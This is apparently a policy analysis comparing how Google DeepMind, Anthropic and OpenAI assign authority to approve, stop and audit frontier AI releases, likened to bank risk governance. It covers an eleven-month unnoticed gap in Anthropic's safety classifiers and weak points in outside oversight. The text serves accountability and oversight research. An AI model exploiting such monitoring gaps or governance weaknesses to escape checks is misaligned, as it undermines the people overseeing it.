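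Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a one-paragraph section on governance. In it, the company says it has clearly defined the responsibilities for assessing and reducing risk and allocated them "across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns. The section names no person, role or committee. Elsewhere in the framework, an unnamed "appropriate governance function" can decide that a small release to trusted testers is safe enough to go ahead without the usual assessment.

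A GovAI researcher welcomed much of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised it for not explaining who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council that advises the board and management on the long-term risks and opportunities of highly capable AI. The council's members are senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists two more bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and a vice-president, reviews projects against the company's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council.

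Of these four bodies, Google describes only the Launch Review forum as approving releases. Outsiders cannot easily tell which body would be told if a released model proved more dangerous than expected, or whether the forum could withdraw the release, though employees may know. As with committees at banks, a forum that exists to approve launches may have little involvement with a model once it is in use.

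### The developers compared with one another and with banks

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises on the risk? | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Several councils; the framework does not say which one advises on a particular model |
| Who approves? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk is central | Leadership | Launch Review forum |
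| Who can stop or delay work? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership; a board committee can delay a release | Launch Review forum for a release; no named role for work already under way |
| What reaches the board? | Approved Risk Reports and quarterly updates on possible breaches of policy | Leadership's decisions on safeguards, which a board committee oversees | Advice from the AGI Futures Council |
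| Who checks the process? | An outside reviewer, about once a year | OpenAI itself, at least once a year | Google itself, at least once a year |

None of the three companies mentions an internal audit function in the governance section of its framework. This is the biggest difference from the bank model. Google may use Alphabet's internal auditors, whom Schuett mentioned in 2022, and the other two companies may have appointed their own since then. Anthropic's outside reviewer does part of an auditor's job but covers only procedure.

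In a bank's second line, a model risk team can challenge a business unit without having built the model. AI developers rely more on senior leaders who advise on or approve models while sharing responsibility for the company's success. This is hard to avoid because there are few specialists, and those best able to judge a new model often work for the company that made it.

AI developers do better than many banks at tying some decisions to thresholds set in advance, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Their frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. The developers have put a lot of work into setting these thresholds, but it is much less clear who operates each safeguard every day and who reads the results.

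### A safeguard gap that lasted eleven months

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page second Risk Report, describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. After finding the gap, the company retrospectively raised its assessment of the risk that its models could help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon, but still rated none of its four main risks above "low".

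The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer overall responsibility for implementation, so the safeguard had a senior owner. The length of the gap suggests that the weakness was at a lower level. Perhaps nobody received regular test results for the affected part of the system, or the tests did not cover it. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, as was the case with Citigroup's disabled check for duplicate orders.

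More frequent Risk Reports would not necessarily have helped, because the executives who approve a report depend on someone else to discover that a safeguard described in it has stopped working. The current schedule would already produce at least one report during an eleven-month gap, since the maximum interval between reports is shorter than that. A more direct remedy would be to send harmless test requests through every product each week and name an engineer who must respond when the filter misses one.

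The reporting rules did work once Anthropic had found the problem. They require the company to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in earlier reports, and employees, directors and outsiders could all read about this one. A company without such a rule could have fixed the filter without disclosing the problem.

### What outsiders cannot learn from the frameworks

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst problems. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the report, but had not expected the company to disclose them all. Readers cannot check from the report itself whether it leaves out worse problems.

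Differences in what companies disclose also make comparisons between them misleading. Anthropic's admission does not show that its filters were less reliable than its competitors', since another developer might have had a longer gap and never found it. Google's single paragraph on governance does not show that its responsibilities are vague in practice, since the company could have detailed internal duties that it chose not to publish. A company with a long public policy might still give its responsible officer too little time to do the job.

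Outside reviewers with access to internal records could settle some of this. Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and do not depend on it for their success, and will let them publish their disagreements. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer. Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a full review only when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The company calls the arrangement an experiment.

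OpenAI's leadership can reject a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, much as a claims handler can override the triage system. It would help if the company published even a few figures, such as how many recommendations the group made in a year, how many leadership rejected, and how long each decision took. If leadership had accepted all of them, outsiders would still need to know whether the group had ever recommended something that would delay a profitable release.
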